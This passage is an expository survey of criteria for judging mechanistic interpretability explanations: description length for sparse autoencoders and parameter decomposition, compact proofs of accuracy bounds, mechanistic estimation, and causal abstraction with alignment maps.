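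Sparsity and description length can also disagree about which features to learn. Suppose two concepts, A and B, sometimes occur together. An SAE can learn one feature for each and use both when they coincide. Or it can learn three: A alone, B alone, and a separate feature for the pair. The three-feature version is always sparser, since a coincidence activates one feature instead of two. Researchers call this feature splitting, and in its worst forms it fills the dictionary with dozens of versions of one concept. If A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, the formulas that Ayonrinde and colleagues give for this case yield the following costs:

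| How often A and B coincide | Active features, two or three learned | Bits per token, two or three learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens, as expected by chance | 0.20 or 0.19 | 0.938 or 0.954 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 or 0.12 | 0.938 or 0.685 |

MDL favours the separate feature for the pair only if the pair occurs often enough to be worth a name.

A hierarchy can also shorten the code. Every bird is an animal, so the sender can first transmit whether something is an animal, and then transmit whether it is a bird only if it is an animal. This takes fewer bits than using separate features for birds and for other animals, but a penalty on $L_0$ would discourage it because it uses more active features.

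Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on the MNIST digits. They trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, kept those that reached the same reconstruction error, and rounded the active values to about five bits each. SAEs with many active features learned small fragments of digits. Those with very few active features learned shapes close to whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest code learned pen strokes that several digits share, which is how a person might describe a digit. The result is encouraging, but it rests on looking at the features of a simple image dataset, and the researchers didn't repeat the search on a language model.

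### Describing the weights

An SAE describes the vectors that pass through a network but not how the network computes them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) studied the weights instead. They observed that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long, so they sought to split the weights into mechanisms with the shortest total description. Their method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models.

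Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices called subcomponents. Each one responds to a single direction in its input and writes to a single direction in its output. A second network estimates which subcomponents the model needs at each token. VPD trains the subcomponents and this second network together to satisfy four requirements:

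- Parameter faithfulness: the parts add up to the model's weights.
- Minimality: as few parts as possible matter for any one input.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: the output stays the same whichever of the unneeded parts are switched off, fully or partly.
- Simplicity: each part contains as little machinery as possible. Without this requirement, the whole model could count as one part.

Mechanistic faithfulness is much stricter than the usual test of a circuit, which switches off all the unneeded parts at once. Parts that cancel each other, like the pairs in the XOR network, look unneeded in that test but count as needed under mechanistic faithfulness.

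Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example to show why the strict version is necessary. It invents a separate part for each training input to produce the model's output on that input, then adds one leftover part so that all the parts sum to the model's weights. On each input, only that input's part is declared needed. Running that part alone reproduces the output perfectly, but the decomposition is a lookup table that anyone could build without examining the model's internals. It fails as soon as some of the supposedly unneeded parts stay on, because they interfere with the output.

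The strict requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the model's output on one sentence and another set explains its output on a second, running both sets together should still give the right output on both. Otherwise, researchers could not combine explanations of single sentences into an explanation of the model.

Testing every combination is impossible, so VPD samples them. For some samples, it switches the unneeded parts partly off at random. For others, it uses an adversary, an optimizer that searches for the combination that damages the output most.

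To make the parts simple, VPD also penalizes parts that matter on many tokens. The argument for this is based on description length. Rounding errors in a part do harm on every token where the part matters, so a part that matters on more tokens requires more precise numbers. The number of bits required grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. The penalty is larger for one part that matters on half of all tokens than for two parts that each matter on a quarter, which encourages VPD to separate unrelated jobs.

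### What VPD found in a 67-million-parameter model

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the table that converts tokens to vectors. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed VPD up to 38,912 subcomponents, and it ended up using 9,972. On average, the model needed 205 of these, or 2.1%, at each token.

They measured how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents running. Lower loss is better, and the last column shows how much of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

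| What is running | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed ones, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed ones | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The increases in loss matter even though they look small, because most of a language model's training goes into small improvements. A description with 205 parts per token corresponds to a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training.

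The adversary did more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far it moved the model's predictions from the original ones, using KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. The divergence reached 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, guessing every token with equal probability would score at most 10.8. So some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts strongly affect the model's predictions.

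Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a correct decomposition need not pass the test perfectly. A network can pack many circuits into the same neurons, and each idle circuit adds a little random interference. An adversary that removes only the interference in one direction can change the output even if the decomposition is right. But they expect that better methods could make the decomposition considerably more robust, and they don't know how much robustness is enough.

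VPD seems to avoid feature splitting. The number of active subcomponents, by a somewhat different count, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available ranged from half to four times the original. Transcoders, which are networks that imitate the model's MLPs using sparse features, kept filling their dictionaries, whatever the size.

The adversary also changed how large a circuit had to be. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents responsible, first without the adversary and then with it.

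| How they chose the circuit | Subcomponents | Probability of "her", circuit alone | Probability of "her", adversary active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the adversary | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| With the adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two readable pathways. One carries the information that the princess is female, and the other detects a verb that a pronoun might follow. Together they are enough to produce "her", and the same six also work for "The lady lost". But they don't suppress the computations in the full model that favour other words. A second example, in which the model closes an angle bracket, gave 14 subcomponents without the adversary and 158 with it.

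In MDL terms, the two circuits describe different data. If the data are only the output on this one sentence, the six-part circuit is the shorter explanation, but it explains almost nothing about what happens when other parts of the model are partly on. This is a problem for the view that the smallest faithful circuit explains best, since Bushnaq and colleagues think most published methods for finding subnetworks share the weakness of their search without the adversary.

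### A short list of weights and a long computation

Bushnaq and colleagues raise an objection to their own method, VPD. It looks for a short description of the weights that the model uses on an input, but they want to understand the computation, meaning the steps that turn the input into the output. They call the description length of the weights "merely a proxy measure" for that of the computation.

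These lengths can be very different. Grünwald notes that a short program can print the digits of $\pi$, so a million digits have a short description. But someone who has read the program can't say what the millionth digit is without running it or doing equivalent work. Similarly, a few subcomponents could interact in complicated ways when their outputs combine inside a neuron, and counting the subcomponents wouldn't reveal this.

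The diagrams of the "princess" circuit have the same limitation. Each arrow has a number for how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on that sentence, but the diagrams give no rule for how the influence works, so nobody could compute the model's output from them alone. Bushnaq and colleagues have preliminary evidence that subcomponents interact more simply than they might in the worst case, but they say the field has no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

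### Which code, and for which reader

All these lengths depend on the code. Naming 20 edges takes 159 bits in Senthil Kumar's graph and 239 in Elimadi's finer graph of the same model. Grünwald acknowledges that a hypothesis can be very long in one code and short in another, so careless use of MDL "is in danger of becoming arbitrary".

The classic reply is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a constant, which doesn't depend on the data. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) shows similarly that universal two-part codes exist and that their minimum lengths differ by at most a constant. But the constant can be as long as a program that translates one language into the other. That could easily be thousands of bits, far more than any difference between two edge lists.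 Grünwald says that we can learn little from the theorem about small datasets. Also, no program can find the shortest description in every case.

Grünwald answers that modern MDL prescribes a specific code, at least for families of probability distributions that meet certain conditions. A circuit with a sentence about each head is not such a family. Yang and colleagues note that a two-part code for a neural network requires rounding the weights, and that the chosen precision affects the result.

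The VPD researchers had to make a similar choice when they grouped subcomponents into larger components. Each time the model needs component $i$, their code adds

$$\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i$$

bits, where $k$ is the number of components, $r_i$ measures the size of component $i$, and $\alpha$ is a number that they set by hand. The logarithm is the cost of naming the component, and $\alpha r_i$ is the cost of its contents. Someone who studies the whole dataset can receive the contents once and then needs only names. Someone who studies a single input needs the contents as well. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to that second reader and produces smaller components. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune it carefully, and they rarely used the groups in their analysis.

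A description can also be extremely short and explain nothing. Yang and colleagues describe a code in which Alice sends Bob the labels instead of the weights. Bob already has the inputs, the network's architecture, its starting weights and the training procedure, so he can train the network himself and end up with the same weights. For someone who has the training data, then, the training recipe is a complete description of the model, and probably far shorter than any list of its mechanisms, but it doesn't explain how the trained model works.

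Ayonrinde and colleagues anticipate part of this problem by adding a requirement unrelated to length, which they call independent additivity. A person should be able to understand each feature separately, and the explanation of several features together should be the sum of their separate explanations. A dictionary of 25,000 features has over 300 million pairs, so nobody could study how each pair interacts. Independent additivity rules out many efficient codes, such as a compressed file in which no single part means anything alone.

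A description that is short for a machine may be long for a person, even if its parts are readable. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model write a label of about eight words for each of the 10,000 most active subcomponents. At that rate, the labels for the 205 subcomponents behind a single token would total about 1,600 words, and a full list for this very small model would total about 80,000, the length of a book. The labels also leave things out. Two subcomponents respond mostly to the tokens right after the start of a text, but their labels seem to omit this.

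Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest description length as a cheaper and less subjective alternative to asking people how interpretable features are. That would work if shorter descriptions were reliably easier for people to understand, but their evidence for this is how the MNIST features look. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model, rather than people, judge whether the examples that activate a subcomponent have something in common.

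## The view that an explanation must shorten a proof

A short description of a network may not be enough to work out what the network will do without running it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by how much of that running it makes unnecessary. They use the explanation to prove that a model performs well, then measure how long the proof is and how much it proves.

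### Turning an explanation into a verifier

The statement to prove is a lower bound on accuracy, such as "this model is right on at least 95% of inputs". The proof consists of a program, called the verifier, that computes a number from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short compared with a record of the program's run, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the amount of computation in the run.

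The explanation determines which computations the verifier can skip. For example, if the order of the inputs hardly matters, the verifier doesn't need to try every order. But order may still have a small effect, and the proof must allow for the most harmful effect it could have. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, which replaces the unexplained parts of the model with the worst possible values instead of zeros or averages. The adversary in VPD also looks for harmful values, but its search can miss the worst case, which a proof has to cover.

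A wrong explanation therefore leads to a bound that is low but still valid. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes two verifiers that use no explanation. The first always returns 0%, which is a valid lower bound on any model's accuracy and takes no computation. The second runs the model on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a very large amount of computation. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a useful bound with much less computation than the second verifier needs.

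### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. There are $64^4$, or 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check them all. The 151 models they trained had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

The models all work in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually gets the highest logit. The positions of the numbers hardly matter, and neither does the direct path, by which the last number affects the output without passing through the head.

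Each part of this account reduces the number of cases the verifier must check. The head's output is a weighted average of what the four numbers contribute, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't do more harm than repeating the most harmful one. The verifier therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. That leaves fewer than a million cases. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

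The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that larger numbers get more attention. Numbers far below the largest get almost none, so the verifier can group them and assume the worst case for the whole group. If the second-largest number is too close to the largest for this to work, the verifier counts the sequence as wrong. Some of these proofs also simplify the table of attention scores, which has an entry for each pair of numbers. Nearly all the variation in the table follows a single pattern, which the verifier can compute exactly before bounding the rest.

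| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without an averaging step | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | $2^{22}$ (4 million) | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the rest | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

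The cubic proof requires about four million times less computation than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The next step cuts computation by another factor of 16 but weakens the bound by another 25 points. The proof adds up several effects that depend on the same number, and taking the worst case of each effect separately can mean assuming that this number has two different values at once. The averaging step removes most of the resulting error.

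The last two proofs save no computation at this size, partly because the verifier still has to multiply out the matrices that do the copying. Gross and colleagues found no way to check those matrices with less computation, and they suspect this is because they don't understand how the matrices copy.

Shorter proofs save more computation as the input gets longer. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, or $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof gave an average bound of 88.4% in under two minutes.

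### What a copy of the model earns

A copy of the model is a perfectly faithful explanation of it, but the verifier would have to run the copy on every input, so it saves no work. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "null interpretation" that provides no understanding of how the network works inside. On this view, unlike the description-length view, the copy gets no credit whether or not the reader already has the weights.

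The view also sets no limit on how much of the network an explanation may cover. The model that finds the largest number has only one head, so there is almost nothing to prune, yet knowing what the head does reduces the computation the proof needs by a factor of millions. Similarly, the smallest faithful circuit in the network that adds a hundred numbers is the entire network, but someone who knows that it adds its inputs can find its average output by adding the average inputs, without running it.

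Gross and colleagues also measure a proof's unexplained dimensionality, the count of numbers it leaves to be filled in by computation. Brute force treats the model as an unknown function with 64 outputs for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the proof with simplified attention scores leaves about 4,000.

However, under this view an explanation has two scores, the tightness of the bound it proves and the computation the proof takes, and there is no rule for combining them. One explanation is clearly better than another if it proves a tighter bound with the same computation, or the same bound with less. But the view doesn't determine whether an explanation that proves a 95% bound in 34 million operations is better than one that proves a 70% bound in 2 million.

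There is also a trade-off between the two scores. Among proofs of the same kind, Gross and colleagues got tighter bounds for models whose attention scores were closer to the single pattern, so the bound reflects how faithful the explanation is. But across kinds of proof, those that used more understanding had looser bounds because they discarded more detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) still consider compact proofs promising. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they compared four interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science and found that compact proofs take many of the criteria into account.

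### Small errors that multiply

The main obstacle to short proofs is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The models compute their attention scores by multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, and what remained looked like random noise. To prove anything, they needed to know how much this noise could change the scores, meaning the largest difference it could make between two numbers competing for attention. They tried several ways of bounding it in one model:

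| Method | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices (exact) | 1.85 |
| Multiply out some of them and bound the last step | 5.67 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Bound the effect one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

On this scale, increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7. The true noise is about a quarter of that, so it rarely changes which number gets the most attention. A bound of 97 guarantees that the largest number gets the most attention only if that number leads by about 14 or more. Fewer than 40% of sequences have such a large lead, which helps explain why the proof using this easier-to-compute bound reaches only 31.6%.

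The bounds that take little computation are so loose because they assume that the noise in each matrix combines with the noise in the next in the worst possible way. In practice, most of it cancels. When Gross and colleagues replaced the leftover entries with random numbers, the largest difference was typically 1.31. So the noise stays small without any special arrangement of the weights, and there is no pattern to use in an explanation. The only way they know to get the exact figure is to multiply the matrices, which is the work they wanted to avoid.

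This is a serious problem for larger models. These proofs dealt with four matrices in one layer, and a large language model has dozens of layers. A worst-case bound can grow with every component even if the real errors stay small. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors stay small. They leave open whether the method can scale, but argue that difficulty proving something about a network reflects difficulty understanding it.

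### Proofs for an MLP and for permutations

Yip and colleagues extended the method to a model with an MLP. The model adds two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 59, so that the total starts again from 0 after 58. Earlier researchers had described what goes into and comes out of the MLP but had treated the MLP itself as a black box. Yip and colleagues found that its 512 neurons approximate an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and for a given frequency $k$ the integral is

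$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Here $c$ is a possible answer, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

With this explanation, Yip and colleagues could bound the MLP's error for every input without checking each one. The bounds were between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the real errors were 3% to 5%. Part of the gap exists because the rectangles overlap in some places and leave spaces in others, and the resulting errors partly cancel. They have no efficient way to calculate how much the errors cancel.

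Wu and colleagues studied networks that combine two permutations of five objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier papers had explained such networks in different ways. One explanation was that each neuron treats certain blocks of permutations, called cosets, alike. Wu and colleagues found a further symmetry. In an idealized version of the network where this symmetry is exact, checking one input settles the result for all of them. Their verifier checks that input, bounds how far the real network's outputs are from the ideal ones, and counts the inputs on which the correct answer's lead is larger than that bound.

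Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and proved nothing for about half. When they examined the failures, they discovered a gap in their understanding, because many of those networks departed from the explanation. In some, for example, a vector that should have been the same across neurons varied.

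The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence against it, because the neurons do treat cosets alike and a better proof might make more use of that fact. They consider a tight bound strong evidence for an explanation, but think a loose one could be due to either the explanation or the proof. Intervention experiments, by contrast, can appear to support a false explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments that earlier researchers had used to support the coset explanation, this time on a network for which it could not be true, the results pointed in the same direction as before.

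### Estimates in place of proofs

A proof arguably has to provide more than an explanation does. Someone who knows that a model attends to large numbers and copies them, and that the remaining noise is small, seems to understand why it gets the right answer. They just have no guarantee against the unlikely coincidence that all the noise lines up. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens.

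The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization that funded their project, has been developing such estimates. The basic idea is to assume that quantities are unrelated unless an explanation gives a reason to think otherwise. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a disaster that happens only if three conditions hold at once. If each has a one-in-a-million chance and the model's structure shows that they are independent, the chance of disaster is $10^{-18}$. Finding this out by random testing would take about $10^{18}$ tests.

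ARC wants these estimates to be mechanistic, meaning they follow from the network's structure and don't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose the structure suggests an average output of 0, but the first hundred inputs tested all give 1. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method would change its estimate only for those hundred inputs until there was an explanation of why the others should also give 1.

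For any network, ARC hopes to find an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. An explanation could do this by simply stating the average, so ARC also requires it to help with randomly chosen questions about the network. ARC allows the explanation to be about as long as the network's list of weights and just as hard for people to read.

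ARC has come closest to this goal for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate how the average, spread and finer statistics of the activations change from layer to layer, without running the network on any inputs. They proved that for high-precision estimates in wide networks, their method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was sometimes over 100 times more efficient, and its advantage was larger for rarer events. However, the computation it needs grows faster with depth than sampling's does, and the inputs in these experiments were drawn from a normal distribution.

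Trained networks are harder because training gives the weights structure. In a mild example, the noise in the attention scores had a true effect of 1.85, well above the 1.31 typical of random numbers, so an estimate that assumed randomness would have been about 30% too low. This estimate is far closer than any of the bounds that take little compute, but it is not a guarantee. In small trained language models, ARC found that a method based on these ideas estimated the chance of rare outputs better than simple sampling, but no better than methods that search for inputs that cause those outputs.

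According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by an ARC researcher, ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and has spent little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. ARC also doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. The researcher writes that continued failure to find good examples "will be a huge red flag".

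## The view that what matters is a correct mapping to an algorithm

Some researchers think that an explanation of a network should generally describe an algorithm rather than a part of the network, as "it adds its inputs" does for the network that adds a hundred numbers. On their view, a mechanism explains a behaviour if the network's internal states match the variables of an algorithm, so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching states. This relation is called causal abstraction.

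### Causal models and interventions

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention overrides one of these rules and fixes the variable at a chosen value. The rules that depend on that variable then run as usual on the new value.

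Their main example comes from psychology. Someone sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to say whether the two pairs are alike in one respect: either both pairs match or neither does. A circuit with seven variables can do this. Its inputs are $A_1$ to $A_4$, each 0 or 1, and its other rules are

$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \quad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \quad C = [B_1 = B_2],$$

where the brackets mean 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Engineers call a rule of this kind an XNOR gate. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), $B_1$ is 1 and $B_2$ is 0, so $C$ is 0. If we intervene to set $B_2$ to 1, $C$ becomes 1, although the inputs haven't changed.

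### A 13-variable network that matches the circuit

Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a small neural network for the same task. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output, so it has 13 variables. The first hidden layer computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3).$$

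If we write $a$ for $h_1 + h_2$ and $b$ for $h_3 + h_4$, the second hidden layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, $a$ and $b$. The output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|a-b| - 0.99\,a - 0.99\,b\big).$$

The paper prints the two weights of 0.99 without a minus sign, but the example works only if they are negative. The example simplifies a network in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) that subtracts these terms.

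The circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network if two things hold. Each circuit variable must have its own group of network variables, with no overlap between groups, and a function that translates the group's values into the variable's value. And after any permitted intervention, translating the network's state must give the circuit's state after the matching intervention. The groups here are:

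| Circuit variable | Network variables | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ to $A_4$ | $x_1$ to $x_4$ | The same value |
| $B_1$ | $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| $B_2$ | $h_3$ and $h_4$ | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| $C$ | $y$ | 1 if $y$ is 0, otherwise 0 |

On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first hidden layer is (0, 0, 1, 0), so $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. The second hidden layer is (0, 1, 0, 1), and $y = 1 - 0.99 = 0.01$. This translates to $B_1 = 1$, $B_2 = 0$ and $C = 0$, as in the circuit.

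Setting $h_3$ and $h_4$ to 0, their values whenever the last two inputs are equal, corresponds to setting $B_2$ to 1 in the circuit. The whole second hidden layer then becomes 0, so $y = 0$ and $C = 1$, and the circuit also gives 1.

We can check every other case just as easily. The output depends on the first hidden layer only through $a$ and $b$, and on any input each of these is 0 or 1.

| $a$ | $b$ | $y$ | $C$ from the network | $B_1$ and $B_2$ | $C$ from the circuit |
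|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 |

The match holds only for hidden values that the network reaches on some input. No input makes $h_1$ and $h_2$ both 1. If we force both to 1, they are equal, so they translate to $B_1 = 1$. But then $a = 2$, and with $b = 0$ the output is 0.02, which translates to $C = 0$, while the circuit gives $C = 1$. For this reason, researchers usually test a mapping with interchange interventions, which set part of the network to the value it has on another input. This is the same operation as resample ablation, but the aim is to change one variable of the algorithm rather than to remove a part of the network.

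### A small algorithm in a large subgraph

The example shows that an explanation can be much smaller than the circuit it describes. Suppose we look for the smallest faithful circuit in this network by setting neurons to zero. On these 16 inputs, we can remove the two neurons that carry $a$ and $b$ to the output, because $|a-b|$ alone gives the right answer. Removing any other node makes at least one answer wrong. The smallest faithful circuit therefore has 11 of the 13 nodes and 18 of the 24 connections. The algorithm has only three gates, and would still have three if each one took a thousand neurons to compute.

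On this view, the size that matters is the size of the algorithm, but causal abstraction alone doesn't determine that size. A copy of the network is a perfect abstraction of it, because each variable can be matched to itself. At the other extreme, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that a model with two variables, an input and an output, can represent any behaviour. That model is also a perfect abstraction, although it leaves out everything inside the network. The definition establishes whether an algorithm is correct at its own level of detail, but researchers have to choose a level that people can understand.

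The mapping also treats leftover parts differently than a circuit does. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the XNOR circuit, but it keeps running and is essential to the output.

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should test such omissions. They compared over thirty ways of scoring explanations, using ten systems whose correct explanations were known and deliberately broken versions of those explanations. Only causal scores reliably distinguished the correct explanations from the broken ones, and only if the tests also intervened on the parts that the explanation left out. Applying this standard strictly would count against the XNOR circuit, because overwriting the second hidden layer changes the answer and the circuit has no variable to account for that change.

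### Alignment maps for trained networks

The hand-built network keeps $B_1$ and $B_2$ in separate neurons, but trained networks usually spread each variable over many neurons that also carry other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in a network trained on the pairs task, no grouping of neurons matched the circuit. They found a match after rotating the activations of a hidden layer so that the axes pointed in new directions.

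Such a rotation is one example of an alignment map, an invertible function $\phi$ that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. Some of these coordinates stand for a variable of the algorithm. To intervene on that variable, researchers run the network on a base input and a source input and apply $\phi$ to both hidden states. They copy that variable's coordinates from the source to the base, undo the map with $\phi^{-1}$, and run the rest of the network on the result.

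*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method for learning the rotation while the network's weights stay fixed. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm determines what the output should be after the swap, and training adjusts the rotation until the network's output agrees. Researchers then score the rotation on new pairs by its interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

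If we allow new coordinates, a circuit can match an algorithm without computing all of its intermediate values. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this risk with another seven-variable circuit. Its variable $D_1$ checks whether the first two inputs are equal, but no other variable uses the result. $D_2$ computes the final answer in one step from all four inputs, and $C$ copies it. The circuit never computes $B_2$, but if we define $B_1$ as $D_1$ and $B_2$ as $[D_1 = D_2]$, it matches the three-gate algorithm exactly, even under interventions.

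The circuit matches the algorithm only because the interventions add a connection that the original circuit lacks. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), $D_1$ is 1 and $D_2$ is 0. Setting $B_2$ to 1 means making $D_2$ equal to $D_1$, whatever $D_1$ is. This connects $D_1$ to the output, so $C$ becomes 1, as the algorithm requires. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that many people would deny that this circuit implements the three-gate algorithm.

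### Why unrestricted maps make the test trivial

Philosophers raised this problem long before neural networks became common. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a physical system computes something whenever we can match its states to a computation's states, then it can trivially compute almost anything. David Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that the system's parts and their causal relations must match too.

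Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this reply isn't enough for neural networks if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that they could be put in a numbered list. This is true of all finite texts.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer. Sutter and colleagues show that this is almost certain for transformers with random initial weights, if the numbers have unlimited precision.
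- In every layer, each possible output can result from some hidden state.
- The algorithm fits in the network. Each of its variables can have a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network, as long as the tests swap in only values that arise from real inputs or from earlier swaps. Two algorithms that work in completely different ways would both get perfect scores.

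The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Since no two inputs share a hidden state, the hidden state identifies the input. It therefore determines the value each of the algorithm's variables would have on that input, even if the network never computes it. The map looks up each value and stores it in its own new coordinate, and the spare coordinates store everything else about the input.

A swap then produces a combination such as "this input, but with the variable's value from that one". The inverse map has to turn this combination into a hidden state, and it can be defined to give one from which the network produces the algorithm's answer. Such a state exists because, at every layer, each possible output can be produced from some hidden state.

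The network only has to keep the inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer. The map supplies the rest of the correspondence to the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, because the map needs perfect information about both the hidden states and the network.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that such maps exist, but not that anyone could find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are. The linear map is a learned rotation or reflection. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, which more or wider layers can make more powerful.

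The first experiment used the pairs task and a small MLP that was over 99% accurate. With linear maps, the two algorithms that check pairs for equality matched the early layers much better than the last layer, which suggested where in the network the equality checks happen. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer suggested where the checks happen.

The most powerful maps also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained MLPs with random weights. The answers are yes or no, so guessing would get about half of them right.

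With all three kinds of map, the score stayed at about 50% for one algorithm, which copies the first object to a variable and then computes the answer in one step. But the theorem guarantees a perfect map for a network that solves the task, and the first object seems recoverable from the hidden states. Sutter and colleagues think the reversible network was too small to learn the map.

They then turned to the IOI task in models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. Their algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm outputs B if the order is ABAB and A otherwise.

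Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size. The match was perfect for models with random weights. For the two smallest models, it was somewhat worse after training than before, though still good.

These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A network with random weights still outputs one name for some hidden states and another name for others. A map trained on correct answers can presumably learn which hidden states produce which name. A score of 100% with such a map is therefore not evidence that a model has learned the algorithm.

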